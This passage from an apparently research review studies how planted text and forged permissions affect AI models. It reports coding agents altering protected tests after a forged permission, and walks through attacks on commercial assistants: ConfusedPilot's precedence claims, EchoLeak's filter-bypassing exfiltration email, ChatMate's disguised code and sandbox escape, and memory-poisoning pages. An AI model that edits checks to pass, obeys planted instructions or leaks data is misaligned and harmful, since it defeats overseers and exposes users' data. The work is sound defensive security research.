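In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested a false permission that directly contradicted a rule. She gave coding agents seven repair tasks, each with a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass. The system's instructions forbade changing the tests. In one condition, the user's message included an unverified claim that someone in charge had allowed the agent to change them.

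The models were Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all from 2026. Zhang varied the instructions and the tools, and recorded every change to a protected test, even if the agent later undid it. The numbers show how many episodes with the forged permission included such a change:

| Set-up | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, limited tools | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
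| Strict instructions, full set of tools | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
| The benchmark's original wording, limited tools | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

In total, agents changed a test in 3 of 52 episodes with the forged permission and in none of the 150 episodes without it. Some of those 150 included a report that another agent had changed the tests and gone unpunished. The forged permission therefore seems to have had an effect that this report didn't, though the strict instructions had warned the agents not to treat other agents' behaviour as permission.

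The models also handled the claim differently. Fable rejected it because a message from that source couldn't override the standing rule, and under the strict instructions it always referred the matter to a human. Gemini usually treated the claim as a security threat and refused. Sol considered changing the test in 5 of 7 episodes with the full set of tools, but in only 1 of 7 with limited tools, where it never made the change. Zhang warns that the full set also allowed actions other than editing, so the experiment doesn't prove that easier editing caused the difference.

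The samples are too small to show that any of these models is safe. If a model accepted forged permissions at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Fable accepted none in 20, which would still happen about 5% of the time if *p* were 14%.

Models should give more weight to the user than to retrieved text, so they might resist a forged permission in the wiki note more firmly than one in a user's message. But Zhang's message openly described the change as outside the agent's scope, which drew attention to the conflict, while the wiki note reads like an ordinary announcement.

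### What makes a model defer

A false permission might persuade a model through the rank of the person it names, the style of the writing or the reputation of its source. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested the effect of rank on 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They added one line to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, stating which answer a person favoured. The person had one of four ranks, from student to senior professional.

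Wrong advice generally did more damage when it came from someone senior. On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% correctly without advice. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. The model also became more confident in its wrong answers.

Some results are odd. On the algebra questions, for example, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 29.5% without advice and 11.4 points higher when a professor endorsed a wrong answer. The method may explain this. Mammen and colleagues took each model's choice directly from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, so even models built for long reasoning could not work through a question before answering. A model that has to guess has good reason to follow a physician, so the results may not apply to an assistant that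 has a clear instruction from its operator.

Mammen and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activations while the models processed correct answers in an expert's style and in a beginner's style, with no job titles in either. When they subtracted the average difference between the two sets of activations as the models answered the medical questions, wrong advice from physicians had less effect. This suggests that models represent an expert's title and an expert's style similarly, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds. If so, Ben could make his note more persuasive by writing like the HR department, without putting Amira's name on it.

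Signs of authority don't always help an attacker. Confundo did better than AuthChain without any official backing. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) found no difference between messages between agents with and without a claim of authority, but its tests could hardly have detected one. In the test on evidence, no agent vouched for an unsupported claim in either condition, across 60 matched comparisons. In the test on permissions, the agents failed so consistently that a claim of authority could not have made the results worse.

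Authority can also help a defender if the system judges it from something other than the text. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five open models to rank websites by authority and compared the results with PageRank, a score based on links from other sites. Given only the domain names, the best model produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 means the same order. Adding text from the sites usually made the rankings worse, but it helped when the models compared two sites of similar standing.

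Yao and colleagues then gave the models 120 yes-or-no questions, each with ten web documents chosen to include both reputable and less reputable sources. Without a filter, Qwen3-14B answered 58.3% correctly. Its accuracy rose to 76.7% when it first scored the sources by their addresses and kept only the highest-scoring document. Keeping only the document most relevant to the question reduced accuracy to 51.7%.

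Nobody had planted text in this experiment, and an attacker could still compromise a reputable site. But a blog can't get a hospital's web address by making a false claim. The pages at Ben's firm may all share a domain, so the model would need the folder or the author instead. An administrator can list approved folders or authors, and ordinary code can apply the list without relying on a model to judge how authoritative a page seems.

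### Training models to rank their instructions

Developers also try to settle such conflicts through training. In a 2024 paper, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy" that prioritises privileged instructions. Zhang summarises the principle as requiring that system-level constraints should prevail over conflicting content from users or third parties.

*The Troy Moment* tested that principle on recent models with a forged permission, and the models followed the principle in 49 of 52 episodes. Results for retrieved text in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* varied much more between models. Neither experiment compared versions of the same model with and without hierarchy training, so they can't show how much the training contributed.

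Fei and colleagues' work on summaries suggests a gap that better training may not close. Newer models flagged almost every planted command but mostly kept planted facts without comment, and a permission can work like a fact. Suppose the firm's prompt forbids showing HR documents to anyone outside HR. The wiki note contradicts this rule, so a model that respects the hierarchy should ignore the note. If the prompt instead tells the model to show people only the documents they are entitled to see, the note doesn't conflict with it. The note appears to supply the missing information about who is entitled, and the model could release the pay-band table while following the operator's rule as written.

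The firm could avoid this by naming the permitted staff in the prompt, but it would then have to update the prompt whenever access changed. The prompt would also contain a copy of the access-control list, which a model may misread.

### A test that is still missing

An experiment on design A would place a false permission in an ordinary document collection, let the search retrieve it along with a restricted file, and count how often the model showed the file to someone the operator's rule excluded. No published study seems to have done exactly this. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* comes closest, but it protected a made-up credential rather than a file with a list of permitted readers. *TRAP* (2026), a test of whether assistants resist attempts to extract private data, includes statements about who may read HR, financial and other company documents, but it puts them in the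 user's query, where they describe the current user as, for example, the HR manager or a general employee.

The other experiments each lack something that the missing test would need:

| Study | Did the search have to find the text? | Did the text grant a permission? | Did the operator's prompt forbid the result? | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues | Yes | No, it gave an order | No | A planted rule in the context |
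| Fan and colleagues | Yes | No, it stated a true rule | No | The attacker's answer |
| Cerruti and colleagues | No, it was in the agent's memory | Yes | No | An unauthorised action |
| Zhang | No, it was in the user's message | Yes | Yes | A change to a protected test |

One might try to combine the results. For a given question, the chance that design A releases the table is

$$P(\text{release}) = P(\text{note and table retrieved}) \times P(\text{model follows the note} \mid \text{both retrieved})$$

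The 85% from the battlefield rules can't be used for the first factor, because it comes from a rule written to match almost any command in a collection of 60 and doesn't require a second document to appear as well. EAL-BENCH's 99.0% comes from models that had no competing instruction, so it can't be used for the second factor. When a competing instruction was present, Zhang's results ranged from 0% to 29% across models and set-ups, in samples of two to seven. The second factor could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to very high, depending on the model and on how the firm has worded its rule.

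A firm can measure how often a false note leads its own assistant to release a restricted file, using a dummy file in place of the real one. Staff would ask the same questions with and without the note in the collection, since a model that releases the file in both cases isn't responding to the note. They would also need many trials, because even if the assistant released nothing in 300 independent attempts, that would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1%.

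## Demonstrations against assistants in commercial use

Since 2024, security researchers have tested planted text on commercial assistants. These products have filters, permission checks and an index that outsiders can't inspect, any of which might stop text that worked in a laboratory. Most of the published cases concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers from an organisation's emails, files, calendars and chats. In nearly all of the published cases, the text gave the assistant orders. Only ConfusedPilot used a document that claimed to outrank other documents, so it is the closest case to the wiki note at Ben's firm.

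### A false sales report

RoyChowdhury and colleagues set their tests in an invented company with three employees. Alice manages sales in one region, Bob is the sales director above her, and Eve sells for Alice's division. The company keeps its files in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, and Copilot uses those files to answer questions.

Alice writes a report on the quarter's fleece jacket sales. Revenue is up by 25% to 65% in each of three areas, and she says the company will expand into a fourth. Eve wants the company to pull out instead, so she writes a second report in the same format, with much lower revenue, decreases instead of increases, and a decision to shut the region's sales operations. She saves it where Alice and Bob can read it. She doesn't need permission to open or change anyone else's files.

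The false report was not enough by itself. When Bob asked about jacket sales, Copilot gave him both versions and linked to both files, so he could see that they conflicted and who had written each. Zou and colleagues would have counted this answer as a success for Eve because it included her false figures, so the result does not necessarily contradict PoisonedRAG, in which a single false text often succeeded.

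Eve then added a sentence to her report stating that it took precedence over all other documents and that Copilot should cite no others. Copilot then told Bob only about the falling sales and didn't mention Alice's report. The sentence worked whether it was at the start, middle or end of the file. The researchers list three wordings of the claim: that the file outranked the others, that its data was the correct data, and that it was the most recent. The last is the least suspicious, since genuine updates also include it.

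Each wording also included an instruction to Copilot not to use other documents, so the tests can't show whether the claim would have worked without that instruction. This matters for Ben's firm because the note about pay bands states who may see them but gives the assistant no instructions.

Bob could still have followed the link and found Eve's name. To prevent this, Eve added a request not to cite the file, giving privacy as the reason, and Copilot presented the false figures without a source. Bob might have taken them for Copilot's own knowledge.

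A third addition was a notice that the information was confidential and not to be shared. Copilot then refused to answer Bob's question, citing security policy, although nothing in Alice's report was confidential. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that either the notice triggered a content filter or the model treated everything in the prompt as confidential, but they couldn't tell which from outside the product.

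This refusal is some evidence that an ordinary confidentiality footer could make an assistant too strict. It isn't conclusive, because the file in the printed example also contained the claim to outrank other documents, and several of the other listed notices, unlike an ordinary footer, specifically prohibited Copilot from using the file.

In the printed conversations, Eve's file gives revenue of $1.1 million for the northern area, but Copilot's answer attributes $11.1 million to her file. That is Alice's figure, which the answer combines with Eve's 65% fall. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. Either Copilot mixed the two reports or somebody retyped the examples, so they are safer to read as illustrations than as transcripts.

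If Bob pastes Copilot's answer into a planning document, the false figures appear under his name, and Copilot may use that document to answer the next person even if Eve has since deleted her report. Under Louck's rules for agent memory, Bob's document would inherit the low trust of its source, but an ordinary shared drive keeps no record that the figures came from Eve.

### Delays and deleted files

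RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long the planted text took to work. They stored between 100 and 500 genuine documents on a topic, drawn from the HotpotQA collection, and added planted ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. Then they asked Copilot the same question over and over and recorded when the answer changed. In each cell, the shorter time is for 1% and the longer for 10%:

| What the planted text achieved | With 100 genuine documents | With 500 genuine documents |
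|---|---|---|
| Copilot ignored other documents | 74–84 seconds | 336–406 seconds |
| Copilot gave no source | 213–262 seconds | 623–687 seconds |
| Copilot refused to answer | 284–374 seconds | 672–712 seconds |
| Copilot gave no source, after already ignoring other documents | 38–43 seconds | 87–107 seconds |
| Copilot refused, after already ignoring other documents | 57–62 seconds | 104–138 seconds |

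The researchers attribute the longer delays to indexing, since Copilot takes longer to process more files. When Eve had access to only half of the 500 genuine documents, the change with five planted files took 587 seconds instead of 336. The researchers don't explain why her access should matter.

The first cell is striking because it involves a single planted file among 100 genuine ones. The tables show that planted text could take effect within minutes, but the paper reports no success rates. A delay can be measured only when the answer changes, and the researchers don't say how often it never did, how many times they repeated each test, or whether Copilot kept giving the new answer once it had appeared.

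They also timed how long Copilot kept using deleted text. Copilot searches an index that it updates at intervals, so a deleted file can remain there for a while. After the researchers deleted Eve's report, Copilot kept repeating its contents for about 42 seconds, with a broken link. When they removed the text but kept the file, Copilot repeated the text for 74 seconds. For genuine documents, the times were 164 and 183 seconds.

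This delay could expose a restricted file. Suppose Amira accidentally shares the table of pay bands with all staff and corrects the mistake before anyone opens it. On an ordinary drive, the mistake would do no harm, but an assistant that indexed the table in the meantime might still quote it to Ben. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about this kind of stored result in 1975.

The tests don't quite establish that Copilot would do so. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe a confidential file shared by mistake, but they timed only the removal of a file or its text. They give no figures for cases where the file stays in place and its owner withdraws someone's permission, a change that a product might handle faster or slower.

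Microsoft has said little publicly about ConfusedPilot. Mohit Tiwari, who co-wrote the paper with RoyChowdhury and others, runs the security company Symmetry Systems. The company's November 2024 account of the work says Microsoft contacted the team after they presented it at the DEF CON hacker conference, but mentions no fix. The Stack asked Microsoft for comment and printed none. A Dark Reading article that CISO2CISO reposted says Microsoft didn't immediately reply. It also says the researchers praised the company as responsive in their paper, but the paper as posted online contains no such remark.

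On their website, RoyChowdhury and colleagues say they saw the same problem in systems built on other models, but they give no results. They blame companies that set up access control badly. If they mean control over who may read what, their own example doesn't support that explanation, because Bob was allowed to read both reports and Eve was allowed to save hers. A comment by David Sancho of the security firm Trend Micro fits the example better. He told The Stack that such systems work better with a closed collection, to which staff can't freely add text.

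### An email that used its recipient's access

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft. Unlike Eve, an attacker using EchoLeak did not have to work for the company. According to Reddy and Gujral's academic case study, *EchoLeak*, an outsider with no account there could obtain data from Copilot by sending one crafted email. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

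The attack used the recipient's access. Copilot could read the recipient's email and the files that the recipient could open, and text in the attacker's email made it send some of this information out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context at the time. A check on the recipient's permissions would have passed, as it did in Bhatt and colleagues' example of the meeting on 7 May, although in that example Alice at least had to approve the reply.

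Reddy and Gujral describe a chain of several bypasses that defeated the checks meant to catch planted text and stop data from leaving. The email got past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise instructions hidden in content, and then past a safeguard that removed links from Copilot's answers. Links can leak data because an assistant can write a secret into a web address on the attacker's site, which receives the secret when a browser requests that address.

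Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) quotes the advisory's description of the flaw as an "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale, and the fix required no action from customers.

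The fix blocked only one attack chain in one product. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. He expects the same problem wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send data out. An assistant that answers from a company's email has the first two by design, so the vendor has the most room to restrict the third.

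### A document that opened a channel to the attacker

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), which Rubrik Zero Labs published in the summer of 2026, describes how an attacker could hold a conversation with the victim's Copilot, reading each answer before deciding what to ask next. This went further than attacks that send out one batch of data.

The attack began with a Word document that looked like routine business correspondence but contained hidden text. The victim uploaded it and asked Copilot to fill in the details. Like many assistants, Copilot can write and run short programs, for instance to draw a chart. It runs them in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection. The hidden text contained an instruction for Copilot to run a program that the attacker had supplied.

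Copilot normally refused to run code that examined the sandbox. Lahav got around this by disguising his code as a harmless performance test, because Copilot judged code by how it looked. In rare cases Copilot inspected the program first and declined to run it, but Lahav doesn't say how often this happened.

The program then used several ordinary software flaws to escape the sandbox and reach the machine underneath, which did have an internet connection. The attacker sent messages in through that machine. The hidden text had contained an order to treat whatever the program returned as instructions, so Copilot carried out the messages with the victim's identity and permissions. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the attacker asked for every document containing passwords, while the victim's screen showed only a harmless reply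 about the uploaded file.

Some protections held. The program couldn't reach other Copilot sessions from inside the sandbox, and Lahav found no other customers' systems reachable from the underlying machine. The damage was therefore limited to what this one victim could open, although in many companies people can open more than they need.

Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed one on 19 March and the sandbox escape in mid-April, and paid him $48,000. He recorded the demonstration after the fixes, so he simulated the internet connection to the attacker, but he says the rest was real. Before the fix, he had also sent uploaded documents out through the machine's real connection.

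Microsoft's notices cover the escape but not the document. MITRE's *CVE-2026-32193* (2026), an entry in the public register of software flaws, describes an authorised attacker running code on Azure Kubernetes Service, a product for running software in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193* states that customers of that service must take action, while HeadTopics reports that companies using Copilot do not need to do anything.

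The two fixes in Lahav's timeline closed the way out of the sandbox but did not change how Copilot treats hidden text in an uploaded file. Text in a document may still be able to influence what Copilot does inside the sandbox, and another sandbox flaw could make that dangerous again. Fiehler (2026), in *Phantom Keystrokes*, an announcement of the research from the same company, calls the attack relatively easy to carry out. That may be true for someone who already has the finished tool, but Lahav had to find and combine five flaws to build it.

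ChatMate also differs from the attacks on RAG systems because the victim uploaded the document to the assistant, so the search didn't have to find it. Lahav demonstrated only the upload, but he says that other routes, including an email like EchoLeak's, could have delivered the same text.

### Slack, Gemini and other Copilot cases

In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor described an attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, that exploited the same weakness as in Microsoft's assistant. A member of a company's workspace posted an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague asked the assistant about a secret key stored in a private channel, the search returned both the instruction and the key, and the answer contained a link that would send the key to the attacker if the colleague clicked it. Slack said that it had patched the problem and had no evidence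 of unauthorised access to customer data.

Noma Security reported a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise in December 2025. The attacker shared a document, calendar invitation or email that contained hidden instructions. When an employee's ordinary search later retrieved it, the assistant gathered data that the employee could read and sent that data out while displaying the answer. The employee did not have to click anything. Google changed how the product works with its retrieval and indexing systems.

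These cases resemble the laboratory attacks more than ChatMate does, because the planted text stayed in the searchable content until somebody asked a question that retrieved it. The Slack attacker needed an account in the workspace, while the Gemini attacker only needed a way to send something to an employee.

Microsoft assigned an advisory number to another Copilot flaw in March 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) explains that hidden instructions in an email or file could alter Copilot's summaries. An attacker could use this for phishing, because a reader who would ignore a suspicious email might trust the same request in Copilot's own words.

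In PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*, a malicious Skill fetched commands from an attacker's server and sent back Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history. A Skill is a package of instructions that extends what an agent can do. This case is on the edge of the category because a Skill is meant to instruct the agent, so the agent had better reason to follow it than a sentence in a sales report.

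### Attacks delivered by a link

Press reports often discuss these cases alongside other attacks on Copilot that put the attacker's words in a web link. Many assistants accept links that fill in a question for the user. If the assistant also submits the question automatically, one click makes it act on the attacker's words as if the user had typed them.

The security firm Varonis found three such attacks. According to Lahav, Reprompt used Copilot's normal internet access to fetch further instructions, each depending on the previous answer. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, reports that a single click could expose email messages, meeting details and one-time login codes. РБК-Україна's *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам*, a news report in Ukrainian, adds that SearchLeak could reach anything the employee was allowed to open. One safeguard failed because it made Copilot's answer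 harmless only once the answer was complete, by which time the browser had already acted on part of it. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

These attacks do not require a document to rank among the top *k* chunks or anyone to plant anything in a knowledge base. Cleaning up the firm's files would not help. Requiring Copilot to ask the user before submitting a question from a link would stop the first step, but it would not have helped against EchoLeak.

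CoSnitch, the third attack, combines the two routes. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that it started with a link, but that Varonis also built a web page that, when Copilot summarised it, wrote the attacker's instructions into the user's permanent memory. Those instructions survived a password change. Of the two routes, only the web page is document-borne. Microsoft lists hidden text in documents, emails and web pages among the ways an attacker can alter an assistant's memory.

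### Which effects the attacks produced

All the document-borne attacks except the stale index relied on text that somebody had planted, but they produced different effects:

| Case | Who wrote the text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ConfusedPilot, claim to outrank other files | An employee | Displacement of other sources |
| ConfusedPilot, confidentiality notice | An employee | Displacement of other sources, in the form of a refusal |
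| ConfusedPilot, stale index | The file's ordinary author | Possible release against policy, with no authority claim |
| Slack AI | A member of the workspace | Misuse of the reader's rights |
| Gemini Enterprise | Anyone who could share an item with an employee | Misuse of the reader's rights |
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could send an email | Misuse of the reader's rights |
| ChatMate | Anyone who could get an employee to upload a file | Misuse of the reader's rights |

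None of these cases involved a document whose claim caused data to be released against policy. In EchoLeak, data reached someone the policy excluded, but that person was the writer of the email, and the requester saw only what they were entitled to see. In the stale-index case, the requester might see a forbidden file, but this would happen because the index was out of date, whether or not the file said anything about access.

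This pattern probably reflects the design of the products more than the good judgement of their models. RoyChowdhury and colleagues explain that Copilot for Microsoft 365 answers from files that the user owns or that others have shared with them. It therefore resembles design B at Ben's firm, where a false permission can't release anything the user isn't already allowed to see. They also excluded privilege escalation from their study, so they weren't looking for such a case.

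The demonstrations therefore provide little evidence about design A, which lacks the check on the requester's rights that limited what these attacks could do. Nobody seems to have published a test of a planted permission on such a system in real use.

### Frequency and use by real attackers

A single successful attack proves that the attack was possible in a particular product at a particular time, and that the product's combined protections didn't prevent it. Laboratory tests with a bare model can't show that those protections failed, which is why vendors pay for reports of such attacks.

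A demonstration gives almost no information about how often an attack works. If a planted document works in 2% of attempts, a researcher who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success, which is enough for a convincing video. The researcher could make the same video if the document worked 98% of the time. Most of these reports also come from security vendors, who have little reason to publish failed attacks. A low success rate would still matter for EchoLeak, because an attacker can send thousands of emails.

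An old demonstration also cannot show whether companies are exposed now. Microsoft has patched EchoLeak, ChatMate and SearchLeak on its own servers, so the published chains should no longer work against Copilot. It is less clear whether ConfusedPilot still works. Its tests are from 2024, no fix has been announced, and Copilot's models and filters have changed since then. Only a new test could show whether the same sentence in a sales report would still remove Alice's figures.

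There is no sign that real attackers have used the three main attacks. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak maliciously, and Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. STAR Labs' *Microsoft Azure Kubernetes Service* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's assessment that the flaw that let ChatMate out of the sandbox had not been exploited and was unlikely to be. That assessment covers only the software flaw. The published accounts of ConfusedPilot mention no real victim either.

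Fiehler compares ChatMate with a real break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. There, an AI agent exploited flaws in the code of a data-processing system, so it isn't an example of a company's assistant believing or obeying a sentence in a stored document.

Some attacks are harder to detect than others, so a lack of known victims is weaker evidence that they have not been used. Data sent to an outside server can leave traces in a vendor's logs, so Microsoft had a way to look for uses of EchoLeak. When an employee plants a false report that misleads a colleague, the only traces are a file with ordinary permissions and the colleague's bad decision, and the company may never connect the two.

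## Tests of language models that decide or label access

Copilot takes each user's permissions from the sharing settings on the files, so the attacks on it give little evidence of how well a language model would set permissions itself. Firms might want a model to do this because labelling by hand is slow and people usually write access rules in ordinary prose. In design C at Ben's firm, a model therefore writes the labels that the gate enforces.

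### Labels for a clinic's records

In October 2026 Thornton and colleagues published a test of that arrangement. They invented a clinic with 105 documents of 21 types, including lab reports, insurance claims and performance reviews. The 24 people requesting documents were ten patients, eight doctors or nurses, and six employees in billing, HR or IT. Each person requested every document, which made 2,520 requests. The researchers wrote the labels by hand and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write documents to match.

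The gate, called Privacy Conductor, uses two parts of each label. The sensitivity tier describes the content, for example "financial" or "internal", and the access-control list names the roles that may read the document. The gate checks four things in order and denies the request at the first failure:

1. The requester has an active role, such as nurse.
2. The role is valid in the setting where the requester is acting, so a doctor doing administrative work can't use a doctor's access.
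3. The document's list includes the role.
4. If the document is about a particular person and its tier calls for it, the requester is assigned to that person.

The fourth check stops a doctor from opening the chart of someone else's patient. With the human labels, the gate permitted 259 requests and denied 2,261, as the policy required. Correct code would always produce this result, because the policy defined the right answers, but the result meant that any later error had to come from a label.

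The researchers then had six models write the labels, one of them with and without extended reasoning. Each model received a document's title, type, subject and full text, together with definitions of the tiers and roles and some general guidance, such as that financial records go to billing staff. Each configuration labelled the whole collection five times. In the table, all columns except the last describe the first labelling:

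| Configuration | Right tier | Right access-control list | Releases against policy | Wrongful refusals | Decisions that varied across five labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
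| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

Overall accuracy makes these results look better than they are. With Opus 4.8's labels, the gate decided 97% of requests correctly, but a gate that denied every request would have scored 90%. GPT-5.4's labels caused the fewest releases, but they led the gate to refuse 100 of the 259 requests (39%) that the policy permits.

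GPT-5.4 got 77% of the lists wrong but caused only nine releases, partly because of the fourth check. If a model wrongly adds nurses to the list for a patient's record, the gate still refuses every nurse who isn't assigned to that patient. A firm like Ben's, which has no such assignments for most of its files, would have less protection against the same mistakes.

To find the cause of each release, the researchers replaced one part of the model's label at a time with the human version. The access-control list caused every release. Compared with the policy, the Claude configurations wrongly added roles to the list two to four times as often as they wrongly omitted them, while GPT-5.4-mini omitted more roles than it added. Changing models would therefore also change how strict a clinic's policy was in practice.

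### Why the text doesn't settle who may read it

Thornton and colleagues argue that no model could reliably recover the lists from the documents, because a document such as a lab report doesn't show whether the clinic lets nurses see it. The law also leaves much of this open, since HIPAA, the US health privacy law, limits who may see clinical records but doesn't specify which nurses in a clinic may see which patients' records.

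The tier was much easier to predict. Nineteen of the 21 document types always had the same tier, and the models had each document's type. Assigning each type its most common tier would have given the right answer for 100 of the 105 documents, or 95%, without anyone reading them. The best model was right for 86%.

The models had only general guidance, but the researchers marked them against nine specific combinations of roles. The models might have done much better with the clinic's full written policy. Better scores would support the researchers' argument, since the answers would come from the policy, but would also mean that the low scores partly reflect missing instructions.

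The repeated labellings avoid this objection because they compare each model only with itself. Between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed across the five runs, although nothing else did. Opus 4.8's labels released between 34 and 57 documents against policy, depending on the run. If a firm labels its files once, its policy depends on which run it happened to keep, and if it relabels them at each request, it could refuse Ben a file and then release it to him an hour later.

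The OpenAI models varied less than the Claude models, but the comparison is unreliable because the researchers set the OpenAI models to pick the most likely output wherever the service allowed it and ran the Claude models at their default settings. Consistency didn't guarantee safety. GPT-5.4-nano changed the fewest decisions, but nine of its 13 changes involved documents that the policy denies. All 40 of GPT-5.4's changes involved requests that the policy permits, and its labels caused the same nine releases in every run.

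A majority vote over the five runs may remove random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that a model makes in most runs. For Opus 4.8, the vote gave 33 releases, barely below the best single run. For Sonnet 5, it gave 66, more than any of the five runs.

The researchers also tested the models on 214 disclosures of health information from real court cases. The models decided directly, without a gate, whether HIPAA permitted the disclosure, prohibited it, or did not apply. GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate, at 87.8%, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. A model that never prohibited anything could have scored up to 90.7%. Because the test included only 20 prohibited disclosures and was run once, the true share of prohibited disclosures that GPT-5.4-mini would permit could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. This failure also has a different cause from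 the clinic's, because the law did supply a rule in these cases and the models misapplied it.

The clinic experiment is limited to synthetic documents from one field. One person's labels served as the correct answers, so the experiment does not show how often two human experts would have disagreed about the same lists. The researchers tested the gate on every pair of person and document, but not in combination with a search or an assistant. They also assumed that everyone acts in good faith.

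### Documents that influence their own label

That last assumption excludes the case that matters most in design C, where Ben writes in his annual review form that the form is open to him. There seems to be no published test of documents written to change their own access labels, but researchers have tested documents written to change other kinds of label.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) is the most relevant paper because its tests used claims of authority. Security teams have begun to use language models to sort computer logs into malicious and harmless, and attackers can influence what a log contains. The paper reports tests of gpt-4o-mini on 120 malicious logs. The model labelled none of them harmless when they contained a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, but without defences it labelled 68% harmless when they contained text that claimed to come from someone senior in the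 security team.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Ranked but Not Stopped* that text added to news articles changed the topic label to one the attacker had chosen in 15% to 54% of eligible cases across five systems. None of the systems had instructions to disregard such text.

An access label might be easier to influence than either of these. A log entry contains evidence of an attack, and a sports report is plainly about sport, so the model can compare a false claim with the rest of the text. Nothing else in Ben's form contradicts his sentence, because the form's contents don't determine who may read it. This is an inference, and a newer model with careful instructions might ignore the claim. A firm could also avoid the problem for standard forms by assigning the label based on document type.

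### Separate parameters for separate files

An access check before the search can't protect what a model has already learned. If Ben's firm fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on its HR files, the pay bands could become part of the model's parameters. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model can leak confidential training data to people with no right to it. Access-control lists on the files don't prevent this because the model can reveal the data without retrieving a file.

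In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) propose grouping documents that require the same credentials and training a separate adapter on each group. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a program can switch on or off without changing the rest of the model. Training on HR files, for example, changes only the HR adapter. When a user asks a question, the surrounding system looks up their credentials and switches on only the adapters for documents they may read.

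Ordinary code therefore makes the access decision instead of the model, as in design B, and a page on the wiki can't switch on the HR adapter. Jayaraman and colleagues prove that their method answers each user only from the general model and the parameters for permitted domains, provided users can't tamper with their credentials. They also reject protections that work only with some probability.

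The difficulty is that most people may read more than one kind of document. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three solutions:

- Switching on several adapters at once and averaging their effects made the answers collapse beyond two domains.
- Merging adapters in advance worked better, but the answers still got worse as the number of merged adapters grew.
- Training a new adapter for every combination of domains gave the best answers, at a much higher cost in computation.

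With *n* domains there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten domains, although a real organisation would probably need far fewer. *PermDoRA* (2026), a later study of interference between adapters, examines the limits of solving this through the geometry of their parameters. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a rival method, calls strict separation impractical because privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from the general abilities that every user needs.

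Jayaraman and colleagues tested the separation by asking questions from one domain with that domain's adapter switched on, and then with another domain's adapter. The difference in accuracy could in theory reach 1, but it reached about 0.50 on a set of factual questions in ten domains, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A gap below 1 doesn't necessarily mean a leak, because the general model may already be able to answer some questions without the right adapter, and an adapter doesn't learn everything it is trained on.

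Jayaraman and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025 and tested it on five public datasets. They did not evaluate retrieval systems or plant hostile documents. A false claim of permission in the training files couldn't give access to another domain, but an adapter could still learn something untrue about the firm's policy from it.

### A model that writes out its authorisation

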